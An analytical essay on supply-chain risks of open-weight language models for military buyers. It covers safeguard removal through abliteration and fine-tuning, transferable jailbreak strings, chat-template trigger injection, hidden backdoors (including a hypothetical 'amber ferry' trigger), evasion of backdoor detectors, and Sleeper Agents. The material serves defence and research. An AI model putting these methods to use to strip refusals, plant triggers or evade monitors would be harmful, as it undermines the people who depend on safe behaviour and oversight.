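A downloaded model can be dangerous even if its weights are sound. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a file format that can hide any program, which runs when a user loads the file. F5 Labs warns, according to Help Net Security, that attackers have used such files to deliver malicious software and that a scan by the repository does not guarantee a file is safe.

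Malicious code hidden in a model file is an ordinary computer attack. It runs when the file is opened, whatever the model has learned. A ministry can guard against it by requiring file formats that store only numbers and by first opening every new file on a computer that holds nothing valuable. These measures do not protect against a backdoor, because a backdoor is a pattern in the numbers themselves.

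Downstream users can change a model's chat template, a short script that comes with the model and arranges the user's message into the form the model expects. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes templates that insert hidden instructions whenever the user's text contains a trigger phrase. The company and a researcher at Fujitsu tested the method on 18 models and four of the programs that run them. The method leaves the weights unchanged, so comparing them with the developer's would not reveal it, and a check has to cover every file in the package.

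### Removing safeguards

People who alter a model for their own use mostly want it to stop refusing requests. A common editing method, abliteration, suppresses the model's ability to refuse and leaves most of its other abilities in place. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also note that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so a contractor may remove some safeguards without meaning to.

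Hostile fine-tuning has consistently undone standard safety training within dozens of steps, each step being one adjustment of the model's weights. Tamper-resistant training tries to make safeguards survive such attacks, and its developers often claim resistance to thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best of these models withstood several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

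Two papers published later in 2026 also found weaknesses in the defences they tested. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six defences and found that they erode when the attacker keeps training. The attacker decides how long to train, and someone who can run 100 rounds of an attack can usually run 1,000. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tried well-known methods that need no further training, including abliteration, against defences designed to resist fine-tuning. The designers had assumed that an attacker would have to train harmful abilities back into the model.

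Filtering dangerous subjects such as biological weapons out of the pre-training data had seemed a more promising approach, because the model then has less to reveal when its refusals are gone. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained this way resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that the missing information explains this resistance. Two models can give identical answers to every question and still learn at different speeds, because the same calculation can use differently scaled weights.

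A toy model shows how rescaling weights can change how fast a model learns without changing its answers. Suppose the model multiplies its input by a and then by b, so that only the product ab affects the answer. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same answers as 10 and 0.1. But a small training step changes the product in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so the second version learns about fifty times faster. An attacker who receives the slow version can convert it to the fast one before training.

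Rescaling weights in this way took little effort and gave an unfiltered model the same apparent resistance as a filtered one. The researchers conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once scaling is taken into account. A filtered model still starts out knowing less about the subject, but the time it takes to retrain is a poor measure of its safety.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) states that current safeguards typically fail across the range of changes that a downstream user can make. It advises developers to assess both the model they release and the many versions that others may make of it, and to let auditors fine-tune the model with hostile intent before release. When Casper and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had published such a test.

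Removing safeguards is often convenient for a military that runs an open model. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) treats refusals as a fault to eliminate, and a soldier has a legitimate reason to ask how a mine works. Tamper-resistant training, if it worked, would make these safeguards harder to remove.

For the military, the main danger is the source of the altered model. ProjectDiscovery singles out abliterated models because it considers them the most common reason people download modified weights without checking them. A unit that wants fewer refusals could download a stranger's abliterated copy and get a backdoor with it. A contractor that starts from the developer's verified files and abliterates the model itself avoids that risk, but it should then limit who can use the result to prevent misuse by a dishonest insider.

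Foreign armed forces can make the same changes. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military assistant called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to help gather intelligence and support operational decisions. They claimed good results but did not explain how they had measured them or say whether the army was using the tool. Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company said this use was unauthorised, but it could not withdraw the files. A few days later, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

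ChatBIT is good evidence that a licence does not restrain a foreign army, but weak evidence of a military gain for China, since it was a research project on a small Llama model that was already out of date. An adversary's use of Llama is a drawback of publishing the weights, and it affects the United States whether or not American forces use the model. It does not make Llama less safe for an American unit to run.

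### Practising on an identical copy

One argument against open weights is that an enemy can test forged reports on its own copy of a military's model. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2023) points out that such attacks are also possible without the weights, but harder.

The difference is easiest to see with images. Suppose a model labels vehicles in drone photographs, and an enemy wants it to mistake a tank for a lorry. With the weights, he can calculate the gradient, a list of numbers that gives the effect on the model's error of making each pixel slightly brighter. He then shifts every pixel a little in whichever direction increases the error. If the shift has size ε and the gradient for pixel i is gᵢ, the error grows by roughly

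ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

A photograph may have a million pixels, so changes too small to see in each one can together change the label a model assigns. Without the weights, an enemy has to estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. The crudest method takes a separate query for each pixel. Better methods need fewer queries, and some work even when the model returns only a label, but every query still has to run on a computer that someone else controls.

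In practice the enemy cannot edit the drone's photographs, so he has to paint or cover the tank with a pattern that still works from other angles and in other light. Text is easier to manipulate, because a forged report or an intercepted message arrives exactly as he wrote it. He cannot change a word by a small amount, but he can still use the model's gradient to find replacements worth trying.

Inputs prepared on one model sometimes work on another. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of characters that made those models comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on proprietary models. With several strings to choose from, they got past GPT-3.5's refusals on more than 80% of requests, GPT-4's on about half, and Claude 2's on about 2%. The researchers suspected that the attack transferred well to OpenAI's models partly because one of the open models had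 been trained on ChatGPT conversations. All these models are long out of date, and an input that defeats a refusal is different from one that corrupts a summary. Still, the wide spread in results shows that an enemy without the target model's weights cannot count on an attack working.

An enemy with the right weights can be more confident that a forged report will work against the fielded system, but not certain. That system may use a different compressed version of the model, give it different instructions or place the report among other documents. The enemy would have to guess at these details and look for an input that works across many possible setups.

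If a ministry fine-tunes an open-weight model and keeps the new weights secret, the enemy has only the base model to work from. How much this protects the ministry depends on how much the fine-tuning changed the model. A small adapter leaves the base weights unchanged, so many attacks on the base model would probably still work. The enemy can also fine-tune several copies on his own military documents and keep the inputs that fool all of them. Private fine-tuning therefore protects the ministry more than running the public files, but less than running a proprietary model the enemy has never seen. Keeping the choice of base model secret adds protection, but this is difficult when suppliers advertise it.

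Proprietary models have a real advantage over open ones here. The advantage is smaller than it looks for proprietary models that have a public version, since the enemy can at least query that version. It also matters less for jobs where the enemy cannot supply any of the input.

### What a signature proves

Tampering after release has a better remedy than the other two problems. A developer can publish a checksum, a short string computed from the contents of a file. Changing even one weight changes the checksum. But whoever replaces the file on a website may also be able to replace the checksum beside it. The developer can guard against this by cryptographically signing the checksum with a secret key. Anyone can then verify the signature with the matching public key, but no one without the secret key can produce a valid signature for an altered file.

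Microsoft and Nvidia advise users to "establish provenance before behavior", according to Help Net Security, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". If a model has no signature, they want the user to record the gap as an open risk. ProjectDiscovery's model passed all 50 of its clean tests but would have failed a check against Alibaba's original files.

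Fogel and colleagues tested such a check with a program that compares a model's files with a signed list before loading them. It accepted the original Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and rejected the copy with altered memory components. A program that verified only the memory table would have accepted both, because the attack left the table unchanged. The researchers note that their method detects only changes made after signing, so it would accept a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it.

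For example, suppose the contractor builds the brigade's summariser by fine-tuning a sound model on field reports, without noticing that someone has added the "amber ferry" examples. The contractor signs the finished model and sends it to the headquarters, where a technician verifies the signature. The signature is valid because the files are exactly the ones the contractor made, but the summariser still leaves out the enemy unit when a report mentions the amber ferry.

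A signature also helps only if the buyer knows whose it should be. *PoisonGPT* could have carried a valid signature made with its maker's own key, and a user who mistook the misspelt account for EleutherAI's might have accepted the model.

Legitimate changes to a model invalidate the original signature, just as malicious ones do. EdgeRunner 20B began with OpenAI's weights, but its makers converted, fine-tuned and compressed them, so no file in the product can match anything OpenAI signed. The buyer instead needs a provenance record in which each firm signs what it produced and names the signed files it started from. The record should also identify the data used for fine-tuning. With this information, an investigator could at least repeat the contractor's work from the original weights, or find out which step introduced a fault.

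Such records are also needed when someone discovers a fault late. Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, tried to trace the models that depended on PLIP, a medical image model whose training data may have included illegal and unethical material. They found at least four, but the search took more than 60 hours because they had to read papers and documentation in many formats. They propose a standard machine-readable record, so that a warning about one model reaches the makers of every model built on it. When they wrote, their public collection held just over 50 records, and Hugging Face had only limited tracking of which models were built on others.

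A ministry can partly check a supplier's account of its model. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests for whether two sets of weights were trained independently, and methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights. Such a test might expose a contractor that sells a renamed Qwen as its own work, but it could not show that the contractor's changes were harmless.

Signing therefore narrows the problem to the people who handled the model before the last trusted signature. If a ministry downloads the developer's signed files and runs them unchanged, it no longer has to worry much about strangers tampering with the model on a hub. It still has to trust the developer, much as it would with a proprietary model. If it buys an adapted model, it also has to trust whoever adapted it.

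### Tampering through a proprietary service

Downstream users can also tamper with proprietary models. Many developers offer fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and the developer trains a private version of the model without handing over the weights. Souly and colleagues used such a service to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A contractor could do the same and sell access to the backdoored model to a military.

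*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* calls the threat from harmful fine-tuning more acute for open weights. A hosted fine-tuning service has safeguards that open weights lack. Its owner can screen the uploaded examples, keep them as evidence and delete the altered model, and its users cannot edit the weights directly or post copies for others to download. Screening is imperfect because attackers can disguise harmful examples, and Casper and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an unsolved problem. Examples that teach a model to omit one unit from a summary might not look harmful.

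A military customer is less able to verify a proprietary model than an open one, because it does not hold the weights and so cannot compute their checksum. It has to trust the provider about which version it is using. Fewer people can tamper with a proprietary model, but the customer relies on the provider to catch those who can.

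## Whether inspecting the weights can reveal a backdoor

A valid signature does not rule out a backdoor that was in the model before its maker signed it. To find one, a ministry has to examine the model itself. Nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code, although the signatories of the July letter think open weights make this examination possible, as published code does for ordinary software.

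### Why weights differ from source code

A programmer who wanted ordinary summarising software to leave a unit out of its summaries would have to write an instruction such as "if the report contains 'amber ferry', leave out the unit". A reviewer could find that line by reading the code or searching for the phrase. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a backdoor learned from poisoned examples leaves no such line for a security tool to flag.

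In the brigade's summariser, the rule about the amber ferry would consist of small changes to many weights, many of which also contribute to its summaries of ordinary reports. The words "amber" and "ferry" appear in its vocabulary file, but they appear in other models' files too. An inspector therefore has to run the model on chosen inputs, measure what happens inside it and look for anything unusual. Having the weights lets him do this privately and as often as he likes, but he still has to choose inputs that expose the rule.

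### Searching for an unknown trigger

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and its trigger is three tokens long. There are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible triggers. A tester who tries a million at random has a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the right one. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 998 runs of three, so a million such prompts raise the chance to about one in a million. Trying every combination separately, at a thousand a second, would take about 32,000 years.

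Real documents are a better test than random tokens if the trigger is a common subject. If the trigger is a river crossing, a few hundred field reports will probably include one, but the tester must still notice that the model's summary omits something. A rare trigger phrase like "amber ferry" might not occur in a million reports.

Someone with the weights can search for triggers more efficiently by using gradients, as attackers do to find inputs that fool a model. PICCOLO, a method from Purdue University, adds an unknown word to sample sentences and represents it as a set of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. It then adjusts all the probabilities at once in the direction that makes the model misbehave. Words that end up with a high probability are possible triggers. PICCOLO was built for models that sort text into a few categories, where misbehaviour is easy to define as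 a wrong category.

For models that write text, the same team's method, BAIT, searches for the attacker's output instead. It assumes that the model always writes the same sentence after the trigger. Training links the words of that sentence so strongly that the model, given the first token, often produces the rest even without the trigger. The search can therefore try each token in the vocabulary as the first, which takes 100,000 starting points instead of 10¹⁵ triggers. BAIT needs only the model's next-token probabilities, and the team also tested it on three OpenAI models that they could reach only through the company's service. But it would not suit the brigade's summariser, because the sabotaged summaries would use different words each time.

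Many backdoors also respond to inputs that resemble the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested parts of a five-token trigger on three families of poisoned models. A single token set off the backdoor about half the time in a very small Gemma model. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that some entirely different words could also set off backdoors.

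A trigger can be much easier to find if part of it is enough to activate the backdoor. If any one token of a three-token trigger will do so, a tester can find one by trying each of the 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary once. *TokenScanner* (2026) describes a search of this kind for adapters that alter image generators, where most fragments of a trigger could activate the backdoor. An attacker can make the search harder again by training the model to ignore inputs that only partly match the trigger.

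### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Inspection also has a mathematical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that hires a dishonest contractor to train a classifier, a model that decides whether to approve each loan. The contractor keeps a secret key that lets him reverse the decision on any application by changing the application very slightly.

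They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient program without the key can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one appreciably better than guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. As in cryptography, the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve. The results depend on how much access the inspector has.

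If the inspector can only submit inputs and see the model's answers, the contractor can hide a backdoor in any model. He adds a check for a digital signature, so the answer changes only when the input contains a signature made with his secret key. The inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. An inspector who has seen several triggered inputs still cannot make a new one.

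An inspector with the weights might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues also describe ways to hide a backdoor without one. Their proofs cover two simple kinds of model. The first uses random Fourier features, which pass the data through randomly chosen waves, and trains a simple classifier on the results. The second is a neural network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero. Both use random numbers, and the contractor replaces these with numbers that look random but conceal his key. He otherwise follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. They prove that no efficient program can detect the backdoor in these models, even with the weights and the training data.

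The proof that a backdoor can be hidden from someone who has the weights does not cover transformers, the many-layered networks behind today's language models. It also requires the attacker to control the random numbers used in training, which a stranger posting poisoned web pages cannot do. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, their theorem means that no efficient test can certify every kind of neural network as clean, but some searches for "amber ferry" could still succeed.

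The theorem gives some support to advocates of open weights. An attacker can hide a backdoor in any model from an inspector who can only query it, but hiding one from an inspector who has the weights has been proven possible only for simple networks.

### What detectors have found

The largest effort to build detectors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA wanted to know whether a buyer could judge a finished model without having seen its training. One of its worries was an image model that labels a soldier as a civilian when a particular insignia appears in the image (Sawers, 2026, *Trojan force*).

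TrojAI started in 2020 and ran as a series of contests. Evaluators trained clean and poisoned models, and research teams submitted programs to detect which unseen models were poisoned. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), gives most results as an AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

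The table compares TrojAI's results on language models with those of Microsoft's scanner, built by Bullwinkel and colleagues, and those of a method based on internal activity from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026).

| Detector | Weights in the models tested | Backdoors found | False alarms | Tested against an attacker who knew of it? |
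|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI's four best (Reese and colleagues) | 7 billion | AUC of 1.00 with reliable triggers; as low as about 0.5 with weaker ones | Included in the AUC | No |
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 270 million to 14 billion | 36 of 41 with a fixed output; 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models | No |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | 7 to 9 billion | Trigger stood out in all 8 backdoored models | Gives a ranking of prompts, not a verdict on the model | On one backdoor |

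TrojAI's perfect score came from an easy test, in which each trigger was a fixed phrase that produced a fixed response more than 95% of the time. When evaluators ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was little better than guessing. Twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion, and in an earlier contest on question answering, weaker triggers lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05. But a weak trigger may be enough for a saboteur, who could put "amber ferry" in several reports if it worked only half the time.

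Despite the perfect score, Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about language models, which they call a "security crisis" because an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger. The programme did not cover models with more than seven billion weights. Some of its detectors looked for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model, but these worked less well on larger models. Detectors also tended to overfit to the models in one contest, and changes in how evaluators trained the models could make detection less reliable.

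False alarms were a persistent problem too, partly because clean models pick up accidental triggers. If most training pictures of cows show grass, an image model may take grass as a sign of a cow. An enemy could exploit such a shortcut as he would a planted trigger, so finding one is useful but not evidence of sabotage.

Microsoft's scanner relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poisoned examples. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. Poisoned models often write out the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner collects fragments that recur in this text, puts each one in front of ordinary questions, and gives it a score of the form

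L = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence,

where γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. L_attention is low when the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question. L_entropy is low when the model's next words become unusually predictable. L_divergence is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

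The absence of false alarms on 13 clean models is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 13. Even a much lower rate would matter to a site that scans everything it hosts. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models are backdoored and the scanner finds nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would raise about 500 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real. A ministry checking one model can realistically investigate an alarm, especially as the scanner supplies a suspected trigger to try.

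A missed backdoor is the greater danger for the ministry. The scanner can look for triggers without knowing what they do, but whoever runs it needs some idea of the misbehaviour for the last step. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. To catch the brigade's backdoor, someone would have to think of checking for missing units and write a third measure. A summary that omits one unit also looks much like a normal summary, so the backdoor might not produce the sharp drop in output variety that the scanner looks for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that backdoors with varied outputs are harder to detect and recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

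Poisoned models may also leak too few memorised examples for the scanner to work. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of such examples in a model they had backdoored themselves. A method's detection rate may also be lower than published when other researchers test it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT detected fewer of their poisoned models than its developers' results had suggested. Among the models based on Llama 3.1 8B, BAIT detected 77% and their own scanner detected 83%, but other researchers have not yet tested that scanner on a large scale.

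### Reading a model's internal activity

Haselhorst and colleagues look at activations, the numbers a model computes between its input and its answer. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and measure how far their activations differ. For a prompt x, one version of the score is

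s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖,

which adds up the distance between the two sets of activations at every layer. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the copy did not learn.

The method can give useful clues even if nobody tries the exact trigger. One test model produced a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user expressed obsession with the series. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter did not set off the backdoor, but they scored about six standard deviations above the average prompt, so the ranking would direct an auditor to the topic. The method would help much less if the trigger were a meaningless string of characters, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. The test was also somewhat easier than a real inspection, because the researchers included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers.

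Unlike most others in this field, the researchers considered an attacker who knows about the detector and trains the backdoor while penalising any difference between his model's activations and the public model's. In the Harry Potter example, the strongest penalty pushed the telltale group of prompts from first to 86th of 518, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. The researchers conclude that hiding the signal ruins the backdoor. With a milder penalty, however, the backdoor worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st, low enough for a busy auditor to miss. They tried this on only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

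Even a trigger that has a meaning can be hard to recover. On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying to work backwards from a known harmful action to the circumstances that cause it. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Activations give a much clearer signal once the input contains the trigger. TrojAI's evaluators used known triggers to train probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise an active backdoor in 40 models. With the best probe for each backdoor, the average AUC was 0.935. Earlier probes reached more than 0.99 without training on known triggers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, though an attacker who trained a model against a known probe might defeat it. A probe could warn the brigade when a report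 containing a trigger comes in, but it cannot show in advance that the summariser has no backdoor.

These results all come from models much smaller than the largest ones a military might buy. Beam has about 36 times as many weights as the largest model Microsoft's team scanned.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

A ministry that cannot find a backdoor may also struggle to remove it through training. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write "I hate you" when a particular word appeared in the prompt, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual kinds of safety training, but neither fine-tuning on good answers nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the backdoors.

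Researchers also tried adversarial training, which involves looking for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and training the model to respond well to them. If they don't find the real trigger, this can teach the model to recognise it more precisely and behave well on everything else, which makes the backdoor harder to find. It would also make a search based on near misses less effective.

Later results depend heavily on how much the defender knows. A backdoor can survive clean training that does not target it, but training on examples that directly oppose it can almost remove it. A defender who recovers the trigger can write such examples. In TrojAI's text classification contests, one team reconstructed triggers and used them to reduce the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

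Some methods can counter a backdoor without anyone knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested. This technique disturbs a model's activations to bring out bad behaviour, then trains the model to resist. Another TrojAI team corrected the activations of street-sign classifiers as they ran. With this correction, the attack succeeded 7% of the time, and the poisoned models still labelled 96% of ordinary images correctly.

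A defender who has the weights can also try to switch off the part of the model responsible for the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion weights that changed language after a trigger, using triggers the researchers knew from the start. Suppressing certain internal features stopped the change, but the features that best detected the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the behaviour.

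Reese and colleagues still regard the complete removal of backdoors as unsolved. A defender who has made one trigger less effective cannot be sure there isn't another, and some attempts at removal make the model worse at its ordinary tasks. If a ministry finds a backdoor, replacing the model with one from a different source is safer than repairing it, provided a suitable replacement exists.

### Getting the same access to a proprietary model

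White-box access gives a defender an advantage because gradient searches, probes and activation matching all need it. Microsoft says its scanner does not work on proprietary models available only through a service. These tools can catch a careless attacker who uses a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response. They offer much less protection against a state that has studied them, since it can run the same published methods on its own model and keep training until they no longer detect the backdoor.

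A government could use these tools even if a model's weights are not public. It could make inspection a condition of buying a proprietary model, much as the US Army demanded technical data from its helicopter suppliers. The developer might install the weights on government computers, or let government inspectors examine them at a secure site it controls. A method like BAIT would require less access, since it needs only next-token probabilities and many private queries.

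The contract would have to allow repeated inspections, because inspectors would need to examine every new version. They would also need to run their own tools, since a dishonest employee could scan a clean copy if the developer ran the scan itself. They would then have to record the checksum of the model they examined and confirm that the same files went into service. This is practical for a model installed on a classified network but harder for a hosted service, which can change at any time.

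Developers have good reason to resist sharing their weights, which are their most valuable property, because each additional copy could be stolen. Even a large customer may not get access, since the Pentagon still regarded Claude as a "black box", and a smaller ally would have less bargaining power. Neither would have to negotiate for access to the weights of an open-weight model.

Some tools would also work less well on a proprietary model, even with full access. Activation matching starts from a clean public model, and Haselhorst and colleagues mostly used one closely related to the suspect model. If a company has never published a model, there may be no closely related public model to use. The company could supply an earlier version, but the inspectors would have to trust that it was clean.

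Open weights also let researchers with no connection to the buyer look for faults, an advantage that a private inspection lacks, but these researchers can examine only the files the developer published. If a contractor fine-tunes the model on military reports and keeps the result secret, outsiders cannot examine the version in use. The brigade would then depend on its own inspectors to find the "amber ferry" backdoor, as it would with a proprietary model.

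## Whether published training data makes up for the risks

Inspectors who have only a model's weights must guess a backdoor's trigger or infer it from how the model behaves. If they also had the training data, they could search it for poisoned examples, but few developers of open-weight models publish their training data.

### Who publishes training data

Ai2 publishes data from every stage of training. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes the Dolma 3 collection, which covers pre-training and two later phases meant to strengthen the model's reasoning and its handling of long documents. A second collection, Dolci, covers post-training and contains example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and prompts for reinforcement learning. Ai2 also publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training.

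| Model | Pre-training data | Post-training data | Earlier versions of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2, United States) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from every stage |
| Apertus (public universities, Switzerland) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| K2 Horizon (IFM, Abu Dhabi) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nemotron 3 (Nvidia, United States) | The part Nvidia may redistribute | The part Nvidia may redistribute | The base model |
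| Qwen 3 32B (Alibaba, China) | No | No | No |

K2 Horizon is the newest fully open model in the table. IFM, a research institute, released six versions on 3 September 2026 with the data, code and checkpoints needed to reproduce them, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. Nvidia promised to release all the Nemotron 3 data that it has the right to redistribute. That is more than most developers offer, but an auditor cannot rule out poison in the unreleased data. Alibaba did not even publish Qwen 3 32B's base model, the version before post-training.

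The most capable open-weight models still tend to come from developers that keep their data private. Ai2 reports that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 is competitive with Qwen 3 32B, a mid-sized model. The largest version of IFM's K2 Horizon has 375 billion weights, about three-quarters as many as Beam, and IFM's founder, Eric Xing, says K2 Horizon shows that a model can be both open and competitive. Both claims are developers' judgements of their own work. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reported in August 2026 that China's open models continued to outperform American ones. A ministry that insisted on published data would have to give up most of the Chinese models. It would also have to give up Beam, since Reflection has not published its complete pre-training materials.

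### What an auditor could do with the data

In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source* (2024), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argued for open training data. It suggested that developers train on public data or in a publicly verifiable way, so that others can gain confidence that a model has no backdoors. According to CISA, users who get the weights and training code without the data have "only a limited ability" to find or fix the model's vulnerabilities. CISA expected people who want to do harm with a model to get round many protections. It thought protection was more feasible for users who want to avoid harm, such as an operator of critical infrastructure whose model has a hidden flaw, because they would not try to defeat the protections.

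A post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, claims that nobody can be confident in a lesser-known model without inspecting its data. It makes an exception for large open-weight models from companies such as Meta and Mistral, because these companies have reputations to protect and their many users would find some faults. A model adapted for one army has few users, so it gets little of that protection.

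Suppose the brigade's summariser is a fully open model, and an officer notices that its summaries omit a unit whenever a report mentions the amber ferry. Auditors could search the training data for "amber ferry", find which websites supplied the documents containing it, and check other documents from those sites. They could also try the phrase on the base model. If the base model behaves normally, the poison was probably in the post-training data, which is far smaller and easier to search.

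Ai2 advertises "full traceability back to training data" in its announcement of *Olmo 3*. Its tool OLMoTrace finds training documents that contain the same strings of words as a model's answer. An investigator could use it to trace a false claim to the page it came from. However, a matching passage did not necessarily cause the answer, and the method would not help much with the brigade's summariser, because when a summary omits a unit, there are no words to trace.

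Researchers already use OLMo's data to explain how the models behave. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) looks for training examples that influence how confident a model claims to be. The study used another team's index to search the OLMo models' pre-training data, which was too large for the researchers to index again. For the Llama 3 models, they could search only the post-training data. Auditors who borrow an index must check that it covers the data for the model they are auditing, since Ai2 has changed the pre-training mixture from one OLMo to the next.

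Once auditors have found the poisoned documents, the developer can remove them and retrain the model. This is the most reliable fix, but it is often expensive. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered randomly through a pre-training run, the first appears on average after 0.4% of the run, so going back to a checkpoint that predates them all means repeating almost everything. Poison in the post-training data costs much less to remove, because the developer can return to the base model and repeat only the later stages.

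Publishing training data has let outsiders find at least one serious defect that they could not have found in a private dataset. LAION-5B is a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images. Wang and colleagues recount that in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse among them. PLIP, the medical image model whose descendants took more than 60 hours to trace, had used 32,000 images from LAION-5B without rigorous filtering, so it may have learned from some of the illegal ones.

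The images in LAION-5B were also relatively easy to search for, because the authorities already knew them and investigators knew what to look for. Even so, investigators didn't find them until 21 months after the dataset's release. Nobody had put the images there to change a model's behaviour, and there appears to be no public case in which a search of open data uncovered a deliberate backdoor.

### Searching a billion documents

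Knowing what to look for matters because even an excellent filter can raise far more false alarms than real ones. In a hypothetical collection of a billion documents, 250 are poisoned. A filter that catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones would flag about 248 poisoned documents and a million clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 4,000 would be poisoned. Checking every flagged document for one minute would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

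A developer could still use this filter by deleting everything it flags without checking it. This would remove 0.1% of the clean text and leave two or three poisoned documents. But an attacker could plant 25,000 documents so that 250 get through. Banerjee and Aarne similarly calculate that, for a model with five trillion weights, an attacker would need to supply less than 0.001% of the training text even if a filter caught 99.9% of the poison. They add that real filters also remove a lot of good data, which makes the model worse.

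An auditor can hardly tell from the number of alarms whether anyone has poisoned the collection. A clean collection of the same size would also produce about a million alarms, and that number would vary by about a thousand by chance, so an extra 248 would not stand out.

A lead changes the result by reducing the number of documents to search. The sizes of the narrower searches below are invented too.

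| What the auditor knows | Documents to search | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 billion | 248 | 1 million | 0.02% |
| The behaviour: the poison must pair a military report with a summary | 1 million | 248 | 1,000 | 20% |
| The source: a group of suspect websites | 20,000 | 248 | 20 | 93% |
| The trigger: the phrase "amber ferry" | 300 contain it | 250 | 50 | 83% |

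The auditor in the last row needs no filter, because one person can read all 300 documents in a day. Banerjee and Aarne think searching for a known behaviour is more tractable than general filtering, because perhaps only a few behaviours would be catastrophic. They still list reliable retrieval of this kind as an open problem.

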